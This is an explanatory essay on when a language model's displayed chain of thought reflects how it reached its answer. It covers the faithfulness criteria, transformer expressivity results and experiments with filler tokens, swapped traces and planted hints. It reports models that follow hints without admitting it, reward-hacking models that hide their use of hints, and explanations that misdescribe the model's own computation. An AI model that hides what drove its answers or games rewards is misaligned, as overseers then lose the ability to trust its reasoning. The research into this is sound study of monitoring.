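# When an AI model's displayed reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and when it does not

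## What a displayed chain of thought is and what it would have to record

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. A user who asks for the perimeter of a triangle may see half a dozen lines of working before the result, and may trust them as a teacher trusts a pupil who shows each step. People disagree about whether that trust is deserved, and they easily confuse three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the answer is right, whether the text describes how the model reached it, and whether the text persuades readers.

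### How a model produces the text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes them through a stack of layers and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs. The same loop produces the displayed reasoning and the final answer, and no separate part of the program records how the network computed them.

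The written tokens do feed back into the computation, though. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a written token. Later runs of the network can therefore use the steps that the user reads, although a given step may contribute little to them. A step is load-bearing if the answer depends on it, so that changing the step can change the answer. Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation although the model has already reached its answer; the term does not imply intent to deceive.

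The first chains of thought came from prompting. Users added an instruction such as "think step by step" to a question, and an ordinary model wrote out some working, often with better results. A reasoning model does this without the instruction because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to high scores more likely. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the resulting text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

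Korbak and colleagues think the difference in training affects how far one can trust the text. When an ordinary model writes a chain of thought on request, training to look helpful and harmless has shaped that text as it has everything else the model writes. Reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly train the chain of thought to look good, and changes it only in so far as this helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The contrast is less clear in practice, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the reply, so training the replies to please can also affect the reasoning. Some researchers also grade the written steps themselves. Neither kind of training rewards accuracy about the model's own computation.

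Developers often cannot turn off reasoning on the newest systems. Anthropic's *Thinking*, another guide for developers, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models among those that reject a request to disable it, although a model may still skip reasoning when a question is simple. OpenAI does not support the "none" setting for reasoning effort on GPT-6 Astra, and Google does not let developers disable reasoning on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

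### Three texts that a user may see

"The model's reasoning" can mean any of three texts. The raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the raw trace. An after-the-fact explanation is a justification the model writes once it has answered, typically because someone asked how it reached its answer.

Most large providers show summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw trace through its API. A different model writes the summary, and newer Claude models return it only if the developer asks. According to the version of its guide written for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and provides a summary on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for withholding them for the older models o3 and o4-mini. Google's Gemini API also returns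 only summaries, and only on request.

DeepSeek is the exception among the four. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its interface returns the chain of thought itself in a field next to the answer, and the mode is on by default. OpenAI treats gpt-oss, its open-weight model that anyone can download and run, differently from its hosted models. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the raw trace unless a request excludes it. All of these documents cover interfaces for programmers, and a company's own chat application may show something different.

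A summary may misdescribe the raw trace, which may itself misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer who never sees the raw trace cannot check this. Anthropic also notes that the model doing the reasoning does not receive the summary, so the answer cannot depend on any sentence in it. Google nevertheless advises developers who get a disappointing result to study the thought summaries, where they can see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion". That advice is sound only if the summary is close to the raw trace and the raw trace is close to how the model reached its answer.

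A sample question in OpenAI's guide asks for the capital of France. The answer is one plain sentence, but the sample summary runs to more than seventy words. It describes the question as straightforward, raises the option of adding a touch of the city's charm, and ends with a decision to be brief. The summary may accurately record some deliberation about style, but it contains nothing about how the model came up with Paris.

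Explanations given after an answer are even further removed from how the model reached it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. Part of that activity resembled a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and another part performed a calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of chain of thought, but strictly it is a failure of after-the-fact explanation, because the model gave its account in reply to a later question. The example does not by itself show that working written before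 an answer is equally unreliable.

### Correct, faithful and plausible

At its best, a chain of thought is like a garage receipt: it is evidence that the listed work was done, but not that it was done well. A chain of thought can also list steps the model never performed or omit the step that led to the answer, and a reader may not be able to detect either problem from the text alone.

Reasoning text is faithful if it correctly describes the factors that produced the answer and how they did so. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Correctness describes only the answer. Plausible text matters most when the answer is wrong, because it can lead readers to accept the AI system's wrong answer, which is called over-reliance.

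Barez and colleagues work with a small problem, the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model answers in six steps:

1. The perimeter is the sum of all three sides.
2. Two sides are known, 5 and 12, and the hypotenuse is missing.
3. By the theorem of Pythagoras, a² + b² = c².
4. c² = 25 + 144 = 169.
5. c = √169 = 13.
6. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Variations on this problem fill all four combinations. The two unfaithful ones follow illustrations in Barez and colleagues.

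| | Faithful text | Unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The model works out 13 from the legs, adds the sides and answers 30, and the six steps describe that route. | The working gives the hypotenuse as 16, a later line uses 13 without comment, and the answer is 30. |
| **Incorrect answer** | The model forgets to take the square root, uses 169 as the third side and answers 186, and the working shows just that. | The prompt contains a false sum, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model copies it into step 6, answers 32 and never mentions the prompt. |

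A reader can catch both unfaithful examples by checking the steps, since 16 turns into 13 in one and the sides do not add up to 32 in the other. Unfaithful reasoning can also be free of such errors. A triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 is a common textbook example, so a model could recall the perimeter and write the six steps around it. That text would match the faithful, correct version word for word. Because reading cannot distinguish the two, the research relies on experiments and on measurements inside the model.

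### Four conditions, worked through on the triangle

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines a model's process as the complete causal story from input to output, an ideal that every explanation approximates but none fully captures. For a text to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require only a correct causal abstraction, a simplified account that keeps the important causes and the relations between them and may drop the rest. They split this requirement into four conditions.

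*Causal relevance* applies to individual steps. A statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose an experimenter changes step 4 of the triangle to read 25 + 144 = 196. A model that relies on the step will then find a hypotenuse of 14 and a perimeter of 31. If the model still writes 30, without correcting the error along the way, step 4 did not affect the answer. The slip with the 16 violates causal relevance without an experimenter's intervention, because the text contains a wrong length but the answer is the same as if the length were right.

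*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* gives a stricter definition for the link between one step and another. When a model writes step 6 after a question and five earlier steps, one of those steps has a direct causal relation to step 6 if and only if deleting it, and leaving the others as they are, changes what step 6 means. In the triangle example, deleting step 4 would probably change nothing, because step 5 still supplies the 13. The definition counts only direct links, so a step can fail this test and still have contributed to the answer, as step 4 may well have done through step 5.

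*Causal dependence* concerns whether the conclusion rests on the written reasoning or on something else. Barez and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a false sum. Steps 1 to 5 of the model's reasoning are sound and lead to 30, but the model copies 32 from the prompt as its answer. In a hint test, researchers study this experimentally by planting a clue in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the clue mentions it.

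The two conditions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Barez and colleagues judge that the slip with the 16 breaches relevance but not necessarily dependence, since even a botched attempt at the hypotenuse can help the model reach its conclusion. One can read this as distinguishing a step's content from its presence, since the number 16 had no effect but stopping to deal with the hypotenuse may have had one.

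*Completeness* requires the text to disclose all the critical causes. The text doesn't show what replaced 16 with 13, so a reader who followed the written steps literally would get 33. The planted sum also breaches completeness, because the text omits the prompt, which is a cause of the answer. Recall can be a milder breach. If the model partly remembered the answer 30 and partly worked it out, the six steps are true but omit the recall. Barez and colleagues class such shortcuts as "lossy, not false". They say that a chain of thought need not put every internal computation into words, and that it can be informative without matching the computation one to one.

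*Soundness* means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as valid logic and correct arithmetic. The model's omission of the square root violates these standards, and so does the line that gives the sum of 5, 12 and 13 as 32.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but they later call all four conditions jointly necessary. These claims contradict each other, and the model that answers 186 shows why the second should be dropped. Requiring soundness would make that model's text unfaithful, even though the text correctly describes the bad method the model used and shows a reader exactly where the calculation went wrong. Barez and colleagues keep soundness because people may want models whose inner workings are themselves sound and easy to follow. That is a reasonable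 aim for building models, but a poor test of whether a text describes the model at hand. Their one-sentence definition requires only that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. It does not mention soundness, and "faithful" below has that narrower meaning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes completeness as a standard, arguing that verbal explanations are compressed versions of the underlying reasoning and should not be expected to list every influence. Developers do not train current models to report each internal step, even where there is room for it. On this view, some of the text that hint tests mark as unfaithful is only incomplete. The paper discusses simulatability as a practical standard, under which a text has enough detail if an outside observer can use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

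The two positions differ less than their titles do, since Barez and colleagues also allow omissions, as long as no important cause is left out. They disagree about cases like the planted sum. An observer who reads six steps ending in 32 will correctly predict that the model answers 32, so the text can pass the test of simulatability. But the same observer would wrongly predict the model's answer once someone deletes the false sum from the prompt. A reader who wants to know why the model said 32 needs that second prediction, so for them the omission is a serious fault, whether it is called unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

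## Theory: when an answer depends on writing out the steps

The model may have used the six steps for the triangle to find 30, or it may have remembered the number and written the steps around it. Theory can't show which happened in a particular reply, but it can identify tasks that a transformer can't do reliably without writing something down first. When a model does solve such a task, its answer must depend on at least part of what it wrote.

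### Why one run of the network may not be enough

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations at once across the whole text, but it can only build on results from the layers below. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in a single run. A longer prompt adds positions at which the model can calculate, but it doesn't add layers.

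A model can get around this limit by writing a result down. The written result re-enters at the bottom layer, so the next run can use every layer on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. The number of sequential steps can then grow with the length of the text.

Suppose five objects, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5. A user lists four swaps and asks which object ends up in position 3.

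| Swap | Positions exchanged | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | C E A D B |

The answer is A. Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, so a model that writes out the rows does one easy operation at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers at once has to work through all the swaps within its layers. It could use fewer layers by combining swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as swaps 3 and 4, then combining the two results. That takes two rounds for four swaps, three for eight and about ten for a thousand. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

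Recalling the capital of France doesn't require a chain of steps. If the model learned the fact in training, it can retrieve it without an intermediate result. Other questions need a short chain. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked models for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, which requires first finding Chandigarh and then its last letter, h. DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, got 61% of such questions right with no written steps, so a model can often do two steps in one run.

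### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, classify problems by how many tokens a model may write before it answers. In their results, *n* is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to log *n* |
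| About *n* | All regular languages, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The result for zero tokens comes from earlier work. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. Regular languages are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input. Tracking five objects is one of them, because five objects have only 120 arrangements.

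These results rest on assumptions about the network. Merrill and Sabharwal assume its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. To prove what models can do, they also assume an idealized attention mechanism that spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the current token, and a slightly generalized form of the normalization step inside each layer. Their proofs of what models cannot do don't need the assumptions about attention and normalization. The claim that written tokens add power also depends on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. One, which most specialists believe, is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with log *n*.

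Li and colleagues study a network that stores each number in a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. Without a chain of thought, such a network is weaker still, and for long enough inputs it cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. With *T* written tokens, it can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates by computing one gate per token and writing down the result. The network's width must grow with log *n*, where *n* is the input length, and the theorem allows different weights for each length. For rearrangements of five objects, they prove that about *n* tokens are enough and that, if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed-depth network succeeds at every length without them.

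Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on long sequences of rearrangements. Models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement learned the task. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Training had shown them the same intermediate arrangements as extra targets, so their failure was not simply due to missing information. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do largely in parallel, shallow models trained with the same kind of extra targets did well at moderate lengths without writing out any steps.

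The theorems also don't establish how well a large model will do on a particular short list. They rule out a fixed network that works at every length, and a model with dozens of layers may easily handle four swaps.

### When the text should matter

Let *s* be the number of sequential steps a task requires, even with every available shortcut, and let *d* be the number a model can complete in one run. If *s* is no larger than *d*, the model can answer at once, and any text it writes first is optional. If *s* is larger than *d*, the model has to send at least one intermediate result back to its lower layers, and a standard transformer can do this only by writing a token. Written reasoning should therefore matter most when a task requires more steps than the model can complete without it.

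Because *d* differs between models, a small model may need written steps that a large one can skip. How hard a question is for a person is a poor guide to whether a model needs the steps. An obscure date is hard for most people to recall, but a model that has stored it needs only a single lookup. The prediction fits a result in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where probes detected the final answer much earlier in the reasoning on recall questions than on graduate-level science questions.

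Even on a hard task, the argument applies only if the model worked out its answer. A model can also guess, or copy an answer from the prompt, and then write pages of working that played no part in reaching it. The argument also doesn't establish how much of the text is necessary, since a few essential steps may be mixed in with many sentences that don't affect the answer.

A model that needs sequential steps to reach an answer doesn't have to write them in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses designs that feed internal vectors, instead of text, back through the network, and cites a proof that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations. Such a model could do a long serial computation without displaying any of it. Today's standard models pass intermediate results along in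 tokens, which is why readers can see them.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A token can be useful in a computation even if its ordinary meaning differs from what it encodes. In the proofs, the model writes symbols that encode the state of a machine, and any consistent code would work. If a model wrote "rain" for A and "Tuesday" for B in the swap table, and decoded the words the same way, it would reach the same answer.

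Tokens can even help when they contain no information. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration, using a 34-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch. The task was to determine whether any three digit strings in a list sum to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, for example, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. Some training examples included the sums of all pairs as a chain of thought, and others had a row of dots in the same place. A separate model was trained to answer immediately.

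The model could learn the task with or without dots when the lists had six strings. When they had twelve, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, which is close to chance, without them, even though the model without dots had five times as many passes through its training data. On an easier task with pairs, the scores were 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither. Pfau and colleagues then froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available, which suggests the network was doing useful calculations at the dot positions.

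Dots give the network more positions at which to calculate but no more depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. Dots can help a model check many triples in parallel, but they cannot replace the rows of the swap table once the list is long enough. Models also had trouble learning to use them. A model trained only on dots stayed at about 71%, and training on chains of thought in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach models to use dots. The commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on standard benchmarks.

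Larger models do gain from filler, without special training. Brauer and colleagues tested models on chains of small equations. For example, if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? The model has to find that *da* is 81 before it can find the answer, 164. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2, another open-weight model, rose from 18% to 36%. The gains varied by task and model. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them, and Qwen 3 480B, a third large model, did not improve on addition.

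To test whether the dots affected the answer, the researchers copied the internal values stored at the dot positions from one set of equations into another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, although the model gave the exact answer to the problem the values came from in only about 6%. The answer therefore draws on what the network computes at those positions, which a reader can't learn from the dots.

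### Models trained on the wrong traces

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that, unlike dots, looks like reasoning but belongs to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest estimated total distance. Each line of a trace records the algorithm adding a cell to the list or marking one as explored, so a program can check every operation, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

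One group of models was trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. For another group, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had the search record of an unrelated maze. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new loop-free mazes. The other results, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, were as follows.

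| Mazes and training traces | Paths correct before | Paths correct after | Traces valid before | Traces valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | about 97% | 98% |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81% | 43% |
| Cave-like, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and much better on the cave-like mazes. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a right answer with an invalid trace. In a separate test with longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct paths came with a valid trace. When only some of the correct traces were swapped for irrelevant ones, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Valmeekam and colleagues infer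 that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

This is strong evidence that text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general. During training, a swapped trace carried no information about its maze, so training would not have taught the model to store results about the maze in it. The benefit probably had another source, such as the extra positions that dots also provide, or an effect of training on longer sequences. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. If the extra positions explain the benefit, swapped traces should fail on a long enough list of swaps, where the model has to carry forward results about the current problem.

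The models were also small and had never learned from ordinary language, although the group reports broadly similar results after fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3 8B. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning a person can interpret, but they also call it unwise to rely on these tokens for safety monitoring. In another paper, *Position* (2025), the group calls it ironic that doubts about whether the tokens are interpretable have led researchers, such as Korbak and colleagues, to plead for keeping them so. But interpretability may still be worth preserving where it exists, even if training can destroy it.

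### Stored state or an account for a reader

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as stored state that lets the model's next run continue the work, rather than an account written to tell a reader how the work went. The paper compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can read the board and add one word in each interval. Such a person would write down results for later, leave out most of the mental arithmetic, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

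Their main example is the Catalan numbers, in which each number comes from all the earlier ones:

*C*₀ = 1, and *C*ₙ = *C*₀*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*₁*C*ₙ₋₂ + … + *C*ₙ₋₁*C*₀.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people who read a model's reasoning mistakenly assume both that the text is complete and that the model uses its words in their ordinary sense. Suppose a program calculates one number at a time, appends each result to its input, and writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs every earlier number to calculate 42, but the list does not show the sum that produced it, 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. Another program might calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads them back, so its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Similarly, when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might encode something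 unrelated to reconsidering.

Levy and colleagues show that a working chain of thought could be unreadable, but not that the ones models actually write are. Real traces often contain correct sums, sensible subgoals and errors that carry through to the answer, and a theory of stored state has to explain why. They suggest that this is because models learn from vast amounts of human text, in which the words usually lead to the conclusion through their ordinary meaning. A private code would go against that training and take extra computation to write and read.

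Brauer and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They also had DeepSeek V3 solve the equations with written steps, and identified which numbers were present inside the network at each position. Each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it, so when the model wrote 81, it had just been computing 81 and not some other number that 81 stood for. When the model wrote dots instead of steps, the values were spread across the positions in roughly the order in which they form when it answers immediately. The test covers only short arithmetic in a format that the prompt had demonstrated, and it cannot show whether a model that writes "wait, let me check" is actually checking.

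Levy and colleagues go too far in treating it as established that the tokens are not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite show that reasoning text is sometimes incomplete or misleading, but text that stores a model's state can also be faithful. If a model writes out the swap table and uses each row to compute the next, the table both stores its state and correctly describes the steps that mattered. The table omits how the network performed each swap, but a faithful text may leave that out. The whiteboard picture is most useful as a warning that readers can't assume stored state is also a faithful explanation and have to test whether it is.

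The picture also helps distinguish two jobs that a text can do. It can serve as computation by supplying later runs with results they need. It can also serve as rationalization by setting out steps that lead to the answer and let a reader check it, whether or not the model used them. For example, if a model guesses a theorem and then writes a valid proof, the proof shows that the theorem is true but not how the model arrived at it. Levy and colleagues see a tension between the two jobs, because the most efficient notes for the next run might be unreadable, and requiring a clear narrative might make the model leave out something it needs. How often this tension arises in practice is an open question and depends partly on training.

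### What training rewards

Suppose a reasoning model recalls a capital city at once. It could write one line and answer, or it could go through four candidate cities, express doubt, check again and give the same answer. A grader that scores only the final answer gives both replies the same reward, even if the short one states that the model recalled the answer. Training therefore favors neither brevity nor disclosure unless the developer penalizes length or rewards disclosure. If extra text occasionally corrects a wrong answer and never lowers the reward, training may favor longer replies.

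The same applies to bad reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the training of R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, treated an incorrect trace the same as a correct one if it led to a correct answer.

Boppana and colleagues describe the result in terms from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 proposed four maxims that cooperative speakers follow. Such speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more (*Quantity*), say only what they believe and have evidence for (*Quality*), stay relevant (*Relation*), and are clear and orderly (*Manner*). Readers of a chain of thought tend to assume a cooperative speaker, so they take a long deliberation as a sign that the answer was not yet settled.

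According to Boppana and colleagues, rewarding a model for its answers usually encourages Relation and Quality, because irrelevant or false steps tend to produce wrong answers, but it does not encourage Quantity or Manner. This would explain why traces mostly stay on topic and avoid obvious falsehoods, but are too long and do not mention that the model has already settled on its answer.

The maze experiments cast doubt on the part about Quality. In the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell by almost half. Those models had not been trained on human language, so traces from large models may be generally truthful more because of the text the models first learned from than because of the reward. Boppana and colleagues add two cautions. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a more complicated mix of rewards, and their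 framing is less able to explain cases in which a model justifies an answer with reasons that did not produce it. Such cases violate Quality, one of the two maxims that the reward was supposed to protect.

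## Experiments that plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it

Readers usually can't tell when a model justifies an answer with reasons that did not produce it, because they don't know what did. A hint test addresses this by planting one of the causes in the prompt.

### How the test works

The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
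2. Ask again with a clue that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the clue.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought credit the clue.

The score, or mention rate, is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. Suppose a model answers 400 multiple-choice questions and switches to the hinted option on 100 of them when the clue is added. If it credits the clue in 32 of those 100 chains of thought, the mention rate is 32%.

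Some of the 100 answers might have moved anyway, since a model often answers the same question differently on a second attempt. A text that leaves out a clue the model didn't use has omitted nothing. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* set the pattern for most later hint tests, correct for this by assuming that chance switches fall evenly across the options. Say that *S* answers move to the hinted option, *O* answers move to some other option, and *M* chains of thought credit the clue. With *n* options per question, the corrected rate then works out as

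*M* / (*S* − *O*/(*n* − 2)).

The *n* − 2 excludes the model's first answer and the hinted option. If 40 answers in the example moved to the two remaining options, an average of 20 each, then about 20 of the 100 switches to the hinted option were probably luck. The corrected rate is 32/80, or 40%.

The assumption fails when the clue is correct, because a model that retries a question is more likely to land on the right answer than on any particular wrong one. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 science questions wrong, then got 16 of those right when asked again with no clue. If the clues in the example were correct and 40 of the 100 switches would have happened without them, the rate would be 32/60, or 53%. Tests that use only false clues largely avoid the problem.

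### The early results

Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one variant, they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the ordering and argued in detail for the wrong option. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment still counts against the simple picture in which the question shapes the chain of thought and that text alone determines the answer. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of this literature, treats the result as a rejection of that picture.

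Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models. They took questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six types of hint, where X stands for the hinted option.

| Clue | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user suggests X and asks what the model thinks. |
| Consistency | The conversation contains a scripted earlier reply in which the model chose X. |
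| Visual pattern | A black square marks the answer in ten worked examples, and X in the real question. |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question include an answer key that reads X. |
| Leaked grader | A piece of code, supposedly hidden, accepts only X. |
| Unauthorized access | A message states that the model has broken into the system and that the answer is X. |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the clue in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the clue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The rates also varied widely between clues. METR notes that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 60% for a sycophancy clue and 0% for a leaked grader.

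Models switched to the answer suggested by a false hint more often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, plausibly because a model is less confident in its own answer when the question is hard.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes two further results about training. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised mention rates modestly before they leveled off. Chen and colleagues also studied training in which models learned to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the developer did not intend. The models, rewarded only for their answers, came to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

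### Newer models still follow hints

Anthropic later lost confidence in the test for a different reason. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, it wrote that the model used such clues much less than its predecessors, and in some settings "essentially not at all". The test counts only cases where the model switches its answer after seeing the clue, so it yields little data if models stop switching.

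*Hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a 2026 replication on thirty models, contradicts this. An automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the experiments, which a person had mostly designed. Every model, including all ten Claude models, still followed some false hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed the black square on 24% of the questions where it pointed to a wrong option. Newer Claude models did switch to the hinted answer less often than those in the original study, and much less often for false hints than for true ones.

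All thirty models acknowledged false hints more often than true ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from the flaw in the chance correction, and it shrank to 19 points once the analysis dropped questions that a model could sometimes get right without a hint. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is mildly reassuring, because an undisclosed false hint can do a reader more harm. It also makes sense that a true hint is easier to leave out, since a model can follow it and still write a valid derivation, whereas following a false hint often means departing from its own working.

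The newest GPT-5.6 models followed false hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out mentions that were in the raw trace. The same uncertainty applies to the newest Claude models and to Gemini. The replication's writer estimates about an 85% chance that its basic conclusions are all accurate.

### Twelve models with visible traces

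Researchers can read the raw reasoning traces of open-weight models. Young tested twelve of these models on 498 questions with six types of false clue, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five text-based types led models to switch their answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that 69.7% of the traces for those switched answers credited the clue.

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have about the same number of parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Young also did not find a consistent relation between a model's rate and the typical length of its reasoning.

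DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit (the sycophancy hint cites a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject), the hosted model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. The thirty-model replication supports the third reason. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, it also found that R1 mentioned hints far more often than Chen and colleagues had reported, but with the older Claude 3 Opus as judge, the result was close to theirs. The replication also found that R1 followed false hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and nobody has explained this difference.

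The rates also depended on the clue. The table compares Sonnet's verdicts with those of a second method, which searches for telltale phrases and passes the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

| Clue | Switched answers | Credited, according to Sonnet | Credited, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
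| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Leaked grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young reads Sonnet's column as a contrast between social pressure, which models tend not to admit, and rule-breaking, which they usually admit. He doesn't correct for answers that switched by chance, which matter most for clues that rarely work. Each clue could have changed 5,976 answers. The sixth clue, which only reordered the options, changed 186. If 186 of the switches for each of the other clues were also due to chance, the rate of admission would rise from 35.5% to about 50% for the consistency clue, but only from 79.4% to about 84% for unauthorized access. The consistency clue would still have the lowest rate, but by a smaller margin.

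### Admitted in the reasoning, missing from the answer

These rates apply to the reasoning, but many users see only the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same experiment to compare the reasoning with the reply, searching each for words related to the clue.

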